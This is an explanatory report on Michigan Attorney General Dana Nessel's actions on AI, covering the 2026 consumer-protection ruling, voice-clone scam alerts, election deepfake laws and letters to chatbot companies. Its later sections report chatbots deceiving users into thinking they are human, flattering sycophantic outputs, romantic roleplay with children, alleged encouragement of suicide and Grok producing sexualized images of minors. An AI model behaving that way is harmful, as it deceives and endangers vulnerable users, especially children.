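# Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel's actions and statements on artificial intelligence

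## The attorney general's powers and the 2026 ruling on Michigan's consumer protection law

Dana Nessel, a Democrat, is Michigan's attorney general, the state's top legal officer. She took office on January 1, 2019, won a second term in November 2022 and leaves on January 1, 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Dana Nessel*. In November 2026, voters chose Eli Savit, the Democratic prosecutor of Washtenaw County, to succeed her over Doug Lloyd, the Republican prosecutor of Eaton County, according to an Associated Press projection reported in FOX 17's *Democrat Eli Savit to win Michigan’s attorney general race, AP projects* (2026).

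Since 2023, Nessel's office has responded to artificial intelligence (AI) with public warnings, joint letters with other states, court filings and appeals to Congress. Her power to investigate and sue companies for deceiving consumers, whether or not they use AI, comes from the *Michigan Consumer Protection Act* (1976), or MCPA. For most of her time in office, two Michigan Supreme Court precedents kept her from using the act against most licensed businesses. The court overruled both on July 31, 2026, in a case about the price of insulin.

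### From a warning to a lawsuit

An attorney general's mildest option is a consumer alert, which tells residents about a scam or risky product and how to protect themselves. Nessel has issued such alerts about AI scams. An alert imposes no duty on any company. In a multistate letter, many attorneys general jointly make a request or give a warning directly to a company or Congress. The recipient can legally ignore the letter, although a long list of signatures suggests how many states might take an interest later.

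A notice of intended action is more serious, because it normally has to come before a suit under the MCPA. Section 5 requires the attorney general to send it at least ten days before suing, unless a court waives the requirement, and to give the business a chance to stop the practice or meet with the office. The notice does not itself require the business to do anything. A dispute can end at this stage if the attorney general accepts a written "assurance of discontinuance" under section 6, in which the business promises to stop the practice without admitting guilt, and sometimes to repay customers. A circuit court (Michigan's main trial court) can enforce that promise.

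The attorney general's first tool for compelling a company to provide evidence is the civil investigative subpoena. To get one, the attorney general applies to a circuit judge, without the company present, and must show probable cause to believe that the company has broken, is breaking or is about to break the act. If the judge agrees, the subpoena can demand documents and sworn testimony. The company may ask the court to narrow it or set it aside. Knowingly evading it can bring a penalty of up to $5,000, and defying a final order to comply is contempt of court. A subpoena will often come before a notice of intended action, since its purpose is to find out whether there are grounds to sue.

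A lawsuit is the strongest of the five tools, and the only one that can lead to a fine or damages for the deception itself.

### What the act covers

The MCPA applies to "trade or commerce", meaning the business of providing goods, property or services "primarily for personal, family, or household purposes". Advertising counts even if no sale follows. Under that definition, the act covers a company that sells chatbot subscriptions to households but not one that sells software to hospitals for their own use. Whether it covers free chatbots is less certain, though the definition includes the "distribution" of a service as well as its sale.

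Section 3 contains a list of more than thirty banned practices. A business may not:

- claim that a product has characteristics or benefits that it lacks;
- charge a price grossly above the price of similar goods;
- leave out a material fact that the customer could not reasonably have known, where the omission tends to mislead;
- create a probability of confusion about the terms of credit;
- knowingly take advantage of a customer who cannot protect their own interests because of disability or illiteracy.

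A false statement by a chatbot can fit these practices about as easily as one by a salesperson, because none of them is defined by the technology used. The attorney general may write rules to implement the act, but those rules cannot add an unfair practice to the list. Nessel could not have declared by rule, for example, that offering children a companion chatbot (one built to act as a friend, partner or character) is unfair in itself. She would have to show that the conduct falls under a practice already on the list.

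If she sues and wins, the court can issue an injunction ordering the business to stop. The court can also impose a civil fine of up to $25,000 for a "persistent and knowing" violation, and up to $5,000 for each knowing breach of the injunction. These are small sums for a large technology company. A class action is a more serious financial threat. Section 10 allows the attorney general to bring one for the actual losses of everyone living in Michigan or injured there. Consumers can also sue on their own for their losses or $250, whichever is greater, plus reasonable attorney fees.

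All of this applies only if the business is not exempt. In section 4(1)(a), the Michigan Legislature excluded any "transaction or conduct specifically authorized" under laws that a state or federal regulator administers. The dispute over the MCPA has been about that phrase.

### How the exemption swallowed the law

The Michigan Supreme Court first read the exemption narrowly. In *Attorney General v. Diamond Mortgage* (1982), a mortgage company accused of misleading borrowers argued that its real estate broker's license exempted it from the act. The court disagreed, reasoning that a license authorizes someone to work as a broker in general but does not specifically authorize any misrepresentations the broker makes.

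In *Smith v. Globe Life* (1999) the court changed course. An insurer had refused to pay on a dead man's credit life insurance policy, and his child sued, alleging among other things that the company had misrepresented the policy's terms. The court held that the MCPA does not apply when the law authorizes "the general transaction", even if it prohibits the particular misconduct. Selling credit life insurance was lawful and regulated, so the sale was exempt. *Liss v. Lewiston-Richards* (2007) extended this to a licensed home builder whose customers complained of late and shoddy work. The license allowed the builder to build houses, so complaints about how it did so fell outside the act.

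Justice Michael Cavanagh pointed out in his *Smith* dissent that most businesses that sell to households are licensed or regulated, and he predicted that the majority's reading would block nearly all claims. Lower courts later exempted car dealers, car makers, mortgage lenders, real estate agents, plumbers, doctors, casinos and grocery stores. Hood (2026) recounted these rulings in *Attorney General v Eli Lilly and Company*, the opinion that ended the line of cases. Even Kinzer (2026), writing in *Michigan Supreme Court Revives Dead Letter Consumer Protection Act*, a newsletter for Secrest Wardle, which defends businesses, judged the act "essentially a dead letter" by 2015.

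### The insulin case

In January 2022 Nessel asked the Ingham County circuit court for permission to subpoena the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin prices. Her office argued that Lilly's insulin appeared to cost far more in Michigan than abroad, and that its brand-name Humalog cost far more than Lispro, a chemically identical version that Lilly sold as a generic. The office also suspected that Lilly had made misleading statements in promoting Lispro. Its evidence included a telephone survey comparing pharmacies in Michigan and Ontario, which covered eight pharmacies in total.

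The judge found probable cause and authorized the subpoenas, but Nessel did not serve them. On the day she filed the petition, she had also filed a separate complaint asking the court to declare that the MCPA applied to Lilly's conduct. She expected Lilly to raise *Smith* and *Liss* as soon as it received a subpoena, and she wanted to settle the question before her office spent time on an investigation it might have no power to conduct. Lilly agreed to litigate that question first, and both sides put the subpoenas on hold.

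Nessel then lost twice, as she must have expected. She conceded that *Smith* and *Liss* bound the lower courts and exempted Lilly because the law authorized it to sell insulin. The circuit court dismissed her complaint in 2022, and the Court of Appeals affirmed in June 2023. Carrie Munk, a Lilly spokesperson, told Michigan Public (2024) that the appeals court had correctly applied "long-settled law". Munk was right, but Nessel objected to the settled law itself. Only the Supreme Court could overrule its own precedents, and it did so after hearing argument twice.

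Hood wrote for a four-justice majority that included Justices Megan Cavanagh, Elizabeth Welch and Kimberly Thomas. The opinion relies mainly on the statute's text. The word "general" appears nowhere in the exemption; the court in *Smith* had added it. That reading left the words "specifically authorized" with no effect, because holding a license was enough. Sections 17 to 21 also provide for MCPA investigations of banks, utilities, insurers and other heavily regulated businesses, which would make little sense if regulation alone made a business exempt.

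Under the replacement test, a court first identifies the specific transaction or conduct that the plaintiff alleges is unlawful. It then asks whether a law that a regulator administers specifically authorizes that conduct. The exemption applies only if the law does so, and authorizing the line of business in which the conduct took place is not enough. If a regulator has approved a particular practice, a plaintiff still cannot avoid the exemption by calling that practice deceptive, as the court had already said in *Diamond Mortgage*.

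Justice Kyra Bolden, joined by Justices Brian Zahra and Richard Bernstein, dissented, arguing that Nessel lacked standing, the right to bring the question to court. Nessel had not filed a claim that Lilly violated the MCPA, and the two sides agreed on what *Smith* and *Liss* required, so Bolden saw no live dispute about their rights for a court to resolve. In Bolden's view, Nessel had sued only to change the law. Bolden also doubted the underlying theory, since Lilly sets list prices and pharmacies charge the customers. The majority answered that the dispute was real enough because a judge had already authorized subpoenas and Lilly contested Nessel's power to use them. If she had served them, Lilly would have moved to quash them, and the same question would have reached the same court.

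The dissent's procedural argument has some force, but Bolden expressly reserved judgment on whether *Smith* and *Liss* were right. The justices split 4–3 on whether to decide that question, and none wrote in favor of the reading of the exemption that Michigan courts had followed since 1999.

The court sent the case back to Ingham County without finding that Lilly had broken the law. The circuit judge there must determine whether any law specifically authorizes the pricing conduct that Nessel alleges. Kinzer expects a decision on insulin pricing itself to be years away, so Savit will have to continue the case.

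### The objections from business

Nessel called the overruled decisions "abhorrent" in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel on MSC Reversing Controversial Consumer Protection Decisions* (2026) and said her staff would no longer have to turn away parents overcharged for baby formula or buyers misled by used-car contracts. Business groups objected to the ruling. Jim Holcomb, head of the Michigan Chamber of Commerce, said in the Chamber's *Court ruling overturns decades of legal precedent for regulated businesses* (2026) that it exposed regulated employers to "duplicative oversight, expanded litigation risk and higher costs". Brian Calley, who leads the Small Business Association of Michigan (SBAM), said in SBAM's *High Court Restores AG’s Power To Investigate Consumer Fraud* (2026) that it put a significant burden on "Main Street business".

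The majority answered the complaint about predictability better than the one about cost. Hood accepted that more lawsuits might follow but denied that a business has a legitimate interest in relying on immunity for deceptive practices. The appeal to decades of precedent is also weaker than it sounds, because the narrow reading in *Diamond Mortgage* had stood for seventeen years before *Smith*. The complaint about cost is harder to dismiss because an honest business can still face an investigation or a suit, and a customer who wins can recover attorney fees, which Kinzer thinks changes the economics of these cases considerably.

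The attorney general's oversight duplicates another regulator's only if that regulator also polices deception. The Michigan Department of Attorney General says some licensing agencies had no tools to protect consumers from it. Neither the Chamber nor SBAM addressed that point in responding to the ruling. The amount of duplication probably varies a lot from one trade to the next.

The legislature could still reverse the outcome. MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5725* (2026) records a bill that Representative Bill Schuette, a Republican, introduced in March 2026, before the ruling. It went to the House Judiciary Committee, and the Chamber supports it as a way to restore the exemption as courts applied it for decades. Democrats, by contrast, have a Senate bill, Senator Sam Singh's SB 134, that would remove the exemptions *Smith* created, and a House bill from August 2026, recorded in MichiganVotes'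 *2026 House Bill 6305* (2026), that would narrow them by statute.

### What the ruling could mean for AI

The Lilly case did not involve AI, and the opinion does not mention it. Everything below about AI is inference from the court's test and the text of the act.

A hypothetical example is a state-licensed lender that is neither a bank nor a credit union. A chatbot on its website tells a customer that the interest rate on a loan is fixed at 9 percent, but the contract allows the rate to rise to 18 percent after a year. The customer trusts the chatbot, signs, and finds out when the payments go up. On its face, the chatbot's statement causes confusion about the terms of credit, which section 3 bans.

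Before July 31, 2026, the lender could have argued that it was exempt from the consumer protection law because its license authorized it to make loans, and making loans was the general transaction. Courts had already exempted mortgage lenders on that reasoning. A judge would probably have ended the case without considering what the chatbot told the customer.

Now the judge would ask whether any law specifically authorizes a lender to describe a variable rate as fixed, and it is hard to imagine one that does. Section 4 also puts the burden of proving an exemption on whoever claims it, in this case the lender. Nessel's office could therefore seek a subpoena for the chat logs, find out how many other customers got the same answer, and sue. The exemption might well apply, however, if the chatbot had recited disclosure language that a regulator had approved. *Michigan Supreme Court Expands Liability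 Under the Michigan Consumer Protection Act*, a client note from the law firm Butzel, lists the exemption's limits among the questions still open. The $25,000 fine also requires a knowing violation, and a lender may not know what its chatbot is telling people. It would be harder for the lender to claim ignorance after receiving a notice of intended action.

The result may differ if the lender is a bank or credit union. Section 4(2), which the court left in place, bars the attorney general from suing under the MCPA over conduct that the state's banking or credit union laws already make unlawful, although the customer can still sue. Section 4(3) similarly protects insurers for practices that the insurance code prohibits. Kinzer lists insurance companies among the businesses that the ruling exposes, which seems too broad for practices covered by section 4(3).

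The old exemption probably never protected an AI company that holds no license. Hood remarked that *Smith* and *Liss*, oddly, shielded licensed and regulated businesses but not unlicensed and unregulated ones. In *Liss*, the court required a general transaction that the law had "explicitly sanctioned", and a company that needs no permission to offer a chatbot to the public would struggle to point to such a law.

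This is somewhat uncertain because courts did not always require a license. In *Diamond Mortgage*, the attorney general's side gave a grocery store as an example of a business that consumers could still sue if licensed trades were exempt. By 2011, a federal court had exempted grocery stores too. In some later cases, regulation of the product was enough for an exemption, and a well-funded AI company could have tried the same argument.

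If it would have failed, as seems likely, then this exemption never prevented Nessel from investigating an unlicensed chatbot maker under the MCPA during her tenure, and it does not explain why she wrote letters to such companies. The ruling matters more for licensed businesses that are using AI to deal with their customers, such as lenders, car dealers, real estate agents and doctors' offices.

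## Warnings about cloned voices and election deepfakes

The Michigan Consumer Protection Act is little use against criminals who can't be found, and telephone scammers take care to hide. Nessel has relied mostly on warnings against voice cloning, in which AI uses recordings of a person to make speech that sounds like them. For elections, however, Michigan has had laws since February 2024 written specifically for deepfakes, meaning audio, video or images in which AI makes a person seem to say or do something they did not. One of those laws lets Nessel go to court, though there is no sign that she has used it.

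### The scam alerts

The basic scam predates AI. Someone calls a grandparent, pretending to be a grandchild who is in trouble and needs money at once. The caller's voice used to be the weak point because it didn't sound like the grandchild's, but voice cloning largely removes that problem for the scammer.

The Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Warns Consumers About Holiday Scams Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes scammers who clone a person's voice using audio from public social media posts or videos. They then call that person's relatives from a "spoofed" number, so that the phone displays the loved one's number. Using the cloned voice, they claim to be in distress and demand money, often as cryptocurrency, gift cards or a money transfer, all of which are hard to trace or reverse.

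Nessel's office issued its AI scam alert at least four times between December 2023 and April 2026. The first of these, the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Re-issues Alert Warning Consumers About Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was already a reissue. It advised consumers to be wary of any request for money, never depend on caller ID, and hang up and call the person on a number known to be theirs.

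The December 2024 version added deepfake video to the warning. It also included a suggestion that families agree on a code phrase and information on where victims can report a loss. In May 2025 the Michigan Attorney General's office reused the passage on cloning in *AG Nessel Warns Consumers About Rise in Celebrity Impersonation Scams* (2025). The office issued two more versions in 2026, *AG Nessel Reissues AI Scams Consumer Alert* (2026) in March and *AG Nessel Reissues AI Scams Consumer Alert During Money Smart Week* (2026) in April. Both repeat the 2024 advice almost word for word, with new quotations from Nessel.

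One change made the advice worse. In 2023 Nessel told residents to hang up on anyone who claimed to know them and asked for money, gift cards or bank details, however normal the call seemed. Since 2024 the alert has recommended hanging up and calling back "if something feels off", and in April 2026 Nessel added "trust your instinct", but a good clone is dangerous because nothing feels off. She also said "Always verify the situation", which is the safer rule. The code phrase helps too, because it works even against a perfect imitation if the family remembers to ask for it.

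### The WDIV test

For a report by the Detroit television station WDIV in late 2023, Nessel had her staff try the scam on people who knew her. *How to spot AI scammers and stay safe*, the station's account on ClickOnDetroit, describes two attorneys from her office working at laptops while Nessel sat silently in the room. They called her family, friends and coworkers with a clone of her voice built from clips found online. They used the voice to say that she was stranded in Washington, D.C., her belongings had been stolen and she urgently needed money.

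"Many" of the people the staff called believed the voice was Nessel's, including some of her most knowledgeable investigators. The station did not report how many people the staff called or how many were fooled. One employee who was fooled had noticed that the voice was "a little flatter" than Nessel's but thought it "close enough".

The test shows that a voice clone made from public recordings with 2023 technology could fool people who spoke to Nessel every day. Without a count of the calls, it can't show how often they work, and television reports tend to feature the ones that succeed. Nessel's staff also knew whom to call, and she is a public figure with plenty of speech online. The amount of speech available may matter less than it seems, because Matt Loria, a security expert at the IT provider Auxiom, told the station that twenty seconds of audio is ample. More importantly, the station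 did not report that anyone who believed the voice tried to send money. A better test would have counted the calls and included some by a human mimic, to show how much the cloning added.

Nessel's office cited a survey by the security company McAfee in which 77 percent of scam victims who received AI calls lost money, almost a third of them more than $1,000. Because that is a share of victims, it doesn't measure how many people hang up. ClickOnDetroit reported that Americans lost an estimated $1 billion in a year to AI-related scams but named no source for the estimate.

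None of the four alerts gives a figure for Michigan or evidence that the advice changes what people do. The office takes consumer complaints, so it could at least publish how many mention a cloned voice. Nessel also told WDIV that she wanted laws to hold these scammers accountable, but tricking a grandparent out of money is already fraud, and the harder problem is catching the caller.

### AI voices in robocalls

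The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires marketers to get a consumer's written consent before making a robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the act, asked the public how the law should apply to AI, including AI that could serve as "the functional equivalent" of a live person. Telemarketers could avoid the consent rule if a conversational AI voice counted as a human caller.

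Nessel and 25 other attorneys general replied on January 19, 2024, in a comment led by Pennsylvania. They argued that an AI imitation of a human voice is an "artificial voice" and that marketers should need written consent to use one, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition in Comment Letter* (2024). The signers came from states as politically different as Alabama and California.

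Two days later, voters in New Hampshire began receiving calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's presidential primary. On February 8 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act, as the attorneys general had asked. It's hard to know how much their comment contributed, because the fake Biden calls had made the question urgent.

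Nessel also responded to the New Hampshire calls as a member of the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, a group of 51 attorneys general. The task force wrote to Life Corporation, its owner and its executives, alleging that the company had sent the calls and spoofed them to look as if they came from New Hampshire party officials. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel and Bipartisan National Task Force Issues Warning* (2024) reported on February 6 that the task force had demanded that the company stop any unlawful calls. The attorneys general warned that if the company continued, it might be violating the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the Truth in Caller ID Act (a federal law against harmful spoofing) and state consumer protection laws.

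New Hampshire's attorney general separately sent Life Corporation a cease-and-desist letter, and the FCC's enforcement staff sent one to Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the calls, $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges.

### The voter webpage

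On October 15, 2024, three weeks before the presidential election, Nessel launched a webpage on AI and election misinformation and again cited the New Hampshire calls. In the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Launches Website to Combat Election Misinformation from AI* (2024), she argued that technology had made election information easier to find but that AI had also made falsehoods easier to spread.

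The Michigan Attorney General's page *Protecting Michigan Voters from AI-Generated Election Misinformation*, still in use in 2026, explains what a deepfake is and warns that AI can also hold conversations by telephone, email or text with people who think they are dealing with a human. Its main advice, which would work just as well against ordinary rumors, is to check who posted something and then confirm it with a local clerk or another official source. One of its examples is a video of Nessel talking about the election. The page also corrects two false claims, about the number of registered voters in Michigan and the removal of inactive ones, but neither correction concerns AI.

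In July 2026, Nessel's letter to voters on the page asked them to cast their ballots "on or before November 4", but the election was on November 3. The date was probably left over from 2025, when election day fell on November 4. The page lists voting deadlines among the facts that voters should always confirm.

### What Michigan's deepfake laws require

On November 30, 2023, Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed four bipartisan bills on AI in elections, as Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Curbs AI Election Deepfakes Ahead of Key 2024 Races* (2023) reported. The bills created two main rules, which people often confuse.

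The first is a duty to disclose, under which a campaign may use AI as long as it says so. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Michigan* says the duty covers political advertisements and prerecorded phone messages generated with AI. The fine for failing to disclose is at most $250 the first time and $1,000 after that, according to Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news outlet. The Michigan Department of State, which runs elections and is separate from Nessel's office, handles the complaints.

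The second rule is a ban on deceptive deepfakes close to an election. It applies to anyone, not only campaigns, and it carries criminal penalties. Under section 932f of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law*, a person breaks the law by distributing AI-made media that a reasonable viewer or listener would wrongly believe, if all of the following are true:

- the person knows that the media falsely represents someone;
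- the distribution takes place within 90 days before an election;
- the person intends to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and is reasonably likely to succeed;
- the person intends to change how people vote by deceiving them, and is reasonably likely to succeed.

Someone who fakes a recording of a candidate confessing to bribery and posts it two weeks before the vote has probably committed a crime. A voter who believes the recording and passes it on has not, because the voter doesn't know it is false. The maker could also have avoided the ban by including a disclaimer that the recording has been manipulated and depicts speech that did not occur. In an audio clip, a voice must read the disclaimer clearly at the beginning and the end. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout. If the maker edited an existing recording, they must also say where to find the original.

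A first violation is a misdemeanor punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A second violation within five years of a conviction is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $1,000. Elias Law Group, a law firm that works for Democrats, gave only the higher figures in its summary, which makes the law sound harsher than it is for a first offender.

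The attorney general can ask a circuit court for a permanent injunction against the distributor. So can the person depicted, a candidate whom the deepfake harms, and any group that represents the voters it is likely to deceive. Whoever seeks the injunction must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that the distributor knew the deepfake was false.

The law does not allow preliminary injunctions, however, which greatly weakens the civil remedy. A court can issue a preliminary injunction quickly, while a case is still going on, but a permanent one comes only at the end, and few lawsuits finish within 90 days. In most cases voters will have cast their ballots before a judge can order anyone to stop. The restriction does protect candidates from having a court suppress a genuine video in the last week of a campaign, but it leaves Nessel with little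 to gain from suing. The threat of prosecution is likely to deter more people than the threat of a lawsuit.

### One lawsuit and one complaint

The clearest test of the ban came before a special state Senate primary on February 3, 2026. A website and a Facebook page, both since deleted, carried unlabeled AI videos of Jason Tunney, a Republican candidate from Saginaw who is married to a woman. The videos showed him kissing another man and speaking in front of pro-LGBTQ+ messages. When Michigan News Source asked Nessel's office about the videos, her press secretary said it had no investigation at that time. Tunney said the Michigan State Police were investigating. Prosecutors often wait for the police to finish, so Nessel's office may have been doing the same, but there is no public record that she later brought a charge.

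Tunney went to court without Nessel. MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit* reported that he was suing a right-wing personality over the videos. Section 932f provides for an injunction and legal costs but not damages, so a claim for $150,000 would need another legal basis, such as defamation. In *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, Jackson (2026) reported for NPR that the law had "only been used once", by a state Senate candidate who sued, presumably Tunney. By July 2026, then, Nessel had not enforced the ban in either the 2024 or 2026 campaign, and no case of hers from the last months before the November election has come to light.

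The disclosure requirement had led to one complaint by then. It concerned a television ad against Bridget Brink, a Democrat running for Congress, that appeared to show President Donald Trump holding a folder with Brink's picture on it. A Brink supporter told the state that the ad used AI without a disclosure. The group behind the ad, Michigan Values PAC, denied using AI. Reporters ran the ad through two detection tools, and neither found strong signs of AI, according to Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026).

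The complaint also exposed a gap in the law. Legislators intended the disclosure duty to cover federal as well as state campaigns, and Newsday reported in 2023 that it would. But they put it in the Michigan Campaign Finance Act, which excludes federal candidates from its definition of a candidate. The Department of State told Bridge Michigan that it was not applying the duty to federal candidates and was reviewing whether outside groups that spend on federal races must comply. The ban on deceptive deepfakes, in section 932f, expressly covers federal elections.

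One complaint in more than two years could mean that Michigan campaigns mostly obey the law, and some clearly have. In June 2026, Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor, released an ad in which he appeared to drive a tractor at a fallen Whitmer. It ended with an AI version of Nessel explaining that Michigan law required her to say that AI had generated the video. State Representative Matthew Bierlein, a Republican who co-sponsored the law, credits it with preventing worse, though nobody can say what would have happened without it.

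It could also mean that few people recognize an undisclosed AI ad or bother to report one. A study covered in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos nationwide carried no disclosure. That figure includes states with no disclosure law, but a law doesn't guarantee that campaigns will disclose. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an ad by a candidate for governor of New York that used AI images of the sitting governor and New York City's mayor. The ad never mentioned AI, although New York law requires campaigns to disclose it.

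### The free-speech objection

About 30 states regulate election deepfakes, but federal judges have struck down at least three of these laws, two of them in California. In the second California ruling, in August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down a law that allowed lawsuits against people who shared deceptive AI content about elections and exempted satirists only if they labeled their work. Mendez held that the law censored and compelled speech, and that California had less restrictive ways to protect its elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive media", a phrase Michigan also uses. Park found that the ban discriminated by content and by speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026).

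None of these rulings binds a court in Michigan, and Michigan's ban is narrower than Hawaii's in at least one important way. Hawaii prohibited media that posed a "risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes, while Michigan's ban applies only to distributors who know the media is false and intend to deceive voters with it. The first draft, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144*, also covered people who recklessly disregarded whether the media was false, but legislators dropped that standard before passing the bill. Obvious parody falls outside the ban even without a label, because no reasonable viewer would believe it. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that helped write the law, told Bridge Michigan that satire and parody "are protected no matter what".

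These are good answers in the ban's defense, but they may not be enough. The ban still singles out speech about candidates, and it applies only to fakes made with AI. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Jackson that a deceptive video should be treated the same whether it was made with AI, Photoshop or an actor. A judge might ask why Michigan bans a cloned voice but allows an equally convincing human impersonator.

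The disclosure duty is harder to defend against Mendez's point about compelled speech, because it appears to apply even when an ad would fool nobody. No viewer could have thought the tractor video was real, yet Nesbitt's campaign had to label it. The usual justification for labels is that they inform voters, but Brennen said research has found that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads.

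## Chatbots, children and sexual images: letters to companies and the Character.AI bankruptcy

In September 2023, Nessel and 53 other attorneys general asked Congress to create a commission on how abusers use AI to exploit children. She had not yet taken her concerns about AI and children to companies. The attorneys general also wanted federal law to state explicitly that the ban on child sexual abuse material covers images made with AI. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Urges Congress to Study Artificial Intelligence and Its Harmful Effects* (2023) explains that such an image may be an altered picture of a child who has not been abused, a new scene showing a real victim, or a picture of a child who does not exist.

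Representative Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, then introduced a bill to set up the commission. Nessel and 43 other attorneys general endorsed it in June 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Endorses the Child Exploitation and Artificial Intelligence Expert Commission Act* (2024). The commission would have recommended ways for police to prevent, detect and prosecute these crimes. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

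### Two letters about chatbots

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote directly to technology companies. Nessel was not one of them, as the signature pages published with the letter have no entry for Michigan (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The recipients included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity AI and xAI, and smaller companies known for companion chatbots, such as Character Technologies, Chai AI and Nomi AI.

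The immediate cause was a Reuters investigation of Meta, whose internal rules had allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". The attorneys general also cited two lawsuits. One alleged that a sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide, and the other that a Character.AI chatbot had hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents. They argued that conduct illegal for a human is no more excusable when a machine does it.

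The letter was angry, but it asked for very little that anyone could check. Its main instruction was "Don't hurt kids", and it said companies that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it". It set no deadline, required no reply and listed no specific safeguards.

Nessel did sign the next letter, a more specific one that 42 attorneys general sent to the same companies in December 2025. It concerned "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A sycophantic output agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or safety. A delusional output is false or misleading in a way that can draw the user into a false belief, for example that the chatbot is a person.

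The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists six deaths that the letter linked to chatbots. They include the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. In Connecticut, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself. The list also includes a 76-year-old New Jersey man who, according to Reuters, fell while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. These cases are too different to support a single account of how chatbots cause harm, and in several of them the chatbot's role was still disputed in court.

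The attorneys general asked for safety testing, recall procedures for dangerous products and clear warnings to users. They wanted the companies to commit to changes by January 16, 2026, and to arrange meetings with the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices. Any replies would therefore have gone first to those two states, not to Nessel or the public.

### Grok and Michigan's law on sexual deepfakes

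A week after that deadline, Nessel and 34 other attorneys general wrote to xAI, which owns the social media platform X and the chatbot Grok. Users had been using Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs. Some of Grok's images showed children in minimal clothing or sexual situations. The attorneys general wrote that the ability to make these images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", noting that xAI had advertised Grok's permissiveness.

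They asked xAI to explain how it would stop Grok from making such images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. Nessel was blunter in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026), saying xAI "must immediately disable Grok's ability to produce this kind of exploitative material", remove what was already online and report illegal activity to the authorities. Her office announced no deadline.

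By then xAI had already introduced some limits. The attorneys general accepted that these seemed to have reduced the number of images, but they wanted assurance that the limits worked and would last. One of their requests became a legal duty in May 2026, when the federal Take It Down Act began requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images if the person shown asks.

Nessel supported a bill on sexual deepfakes that passed the Michigan House in June 2024 but went no further. Governor Whitmer signed a later bill, the Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act, in August 2025. The act makes it a crime to create or distribute a realistic sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and it allows the victim to sue. The basic offense is a misdemeanor with up to one year in jail. More serious cases, such as when the offender wants to make money or to harass or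 extort the victim, are felonies with up to three years in prison.

The act applies much more clearly to a student who uses Grok to undress a classmate in a photo than to xAI. A prosecutor charging the company would have to show that xAI itself intentionally made or spread the image, and xAI could answer that its user did. Punishing users one at a time also does little about a tool that millions of people can use, so there is good reason to press the company directly, even without a clear legal threat.

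### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies received both of the 2025 letters. Its service, Character.AI, lets people talk with AI characters, including imitation celebrities, cartoon figures, therapists and doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

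The bankruptcy gave the attorneys general leverage that their letters had not, because the company needed a judge's permission to sell its assets and the judge could attach conditions.

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general submitted a notice to the court. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes Nessel's part in it. The attorneys general told the court and potential buyers that the company had unresolved legal problems. They did not yet object to a sale, but reserved the states' right to do so later. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states had investigated the company and tried to negotiate safety terms with it, but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt.

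The states wanted any buyer to accept nine conditions. Among other things, the buyer would have to:

- check users' ages by some means other than asking for a birthdate;
- restrict minors' open-ended chats;
- remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys;
- train AI on users' chats only as far as the users or their parents had validly agreed.

The states also wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale. In 2025, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, but the states pointed out that this was voluntary and that a new owner could reverse it.

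The states made little progress at first. On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that the court would overrule their objections to the rules for the sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract the company filed on November 5 contained none of the nine conditions.

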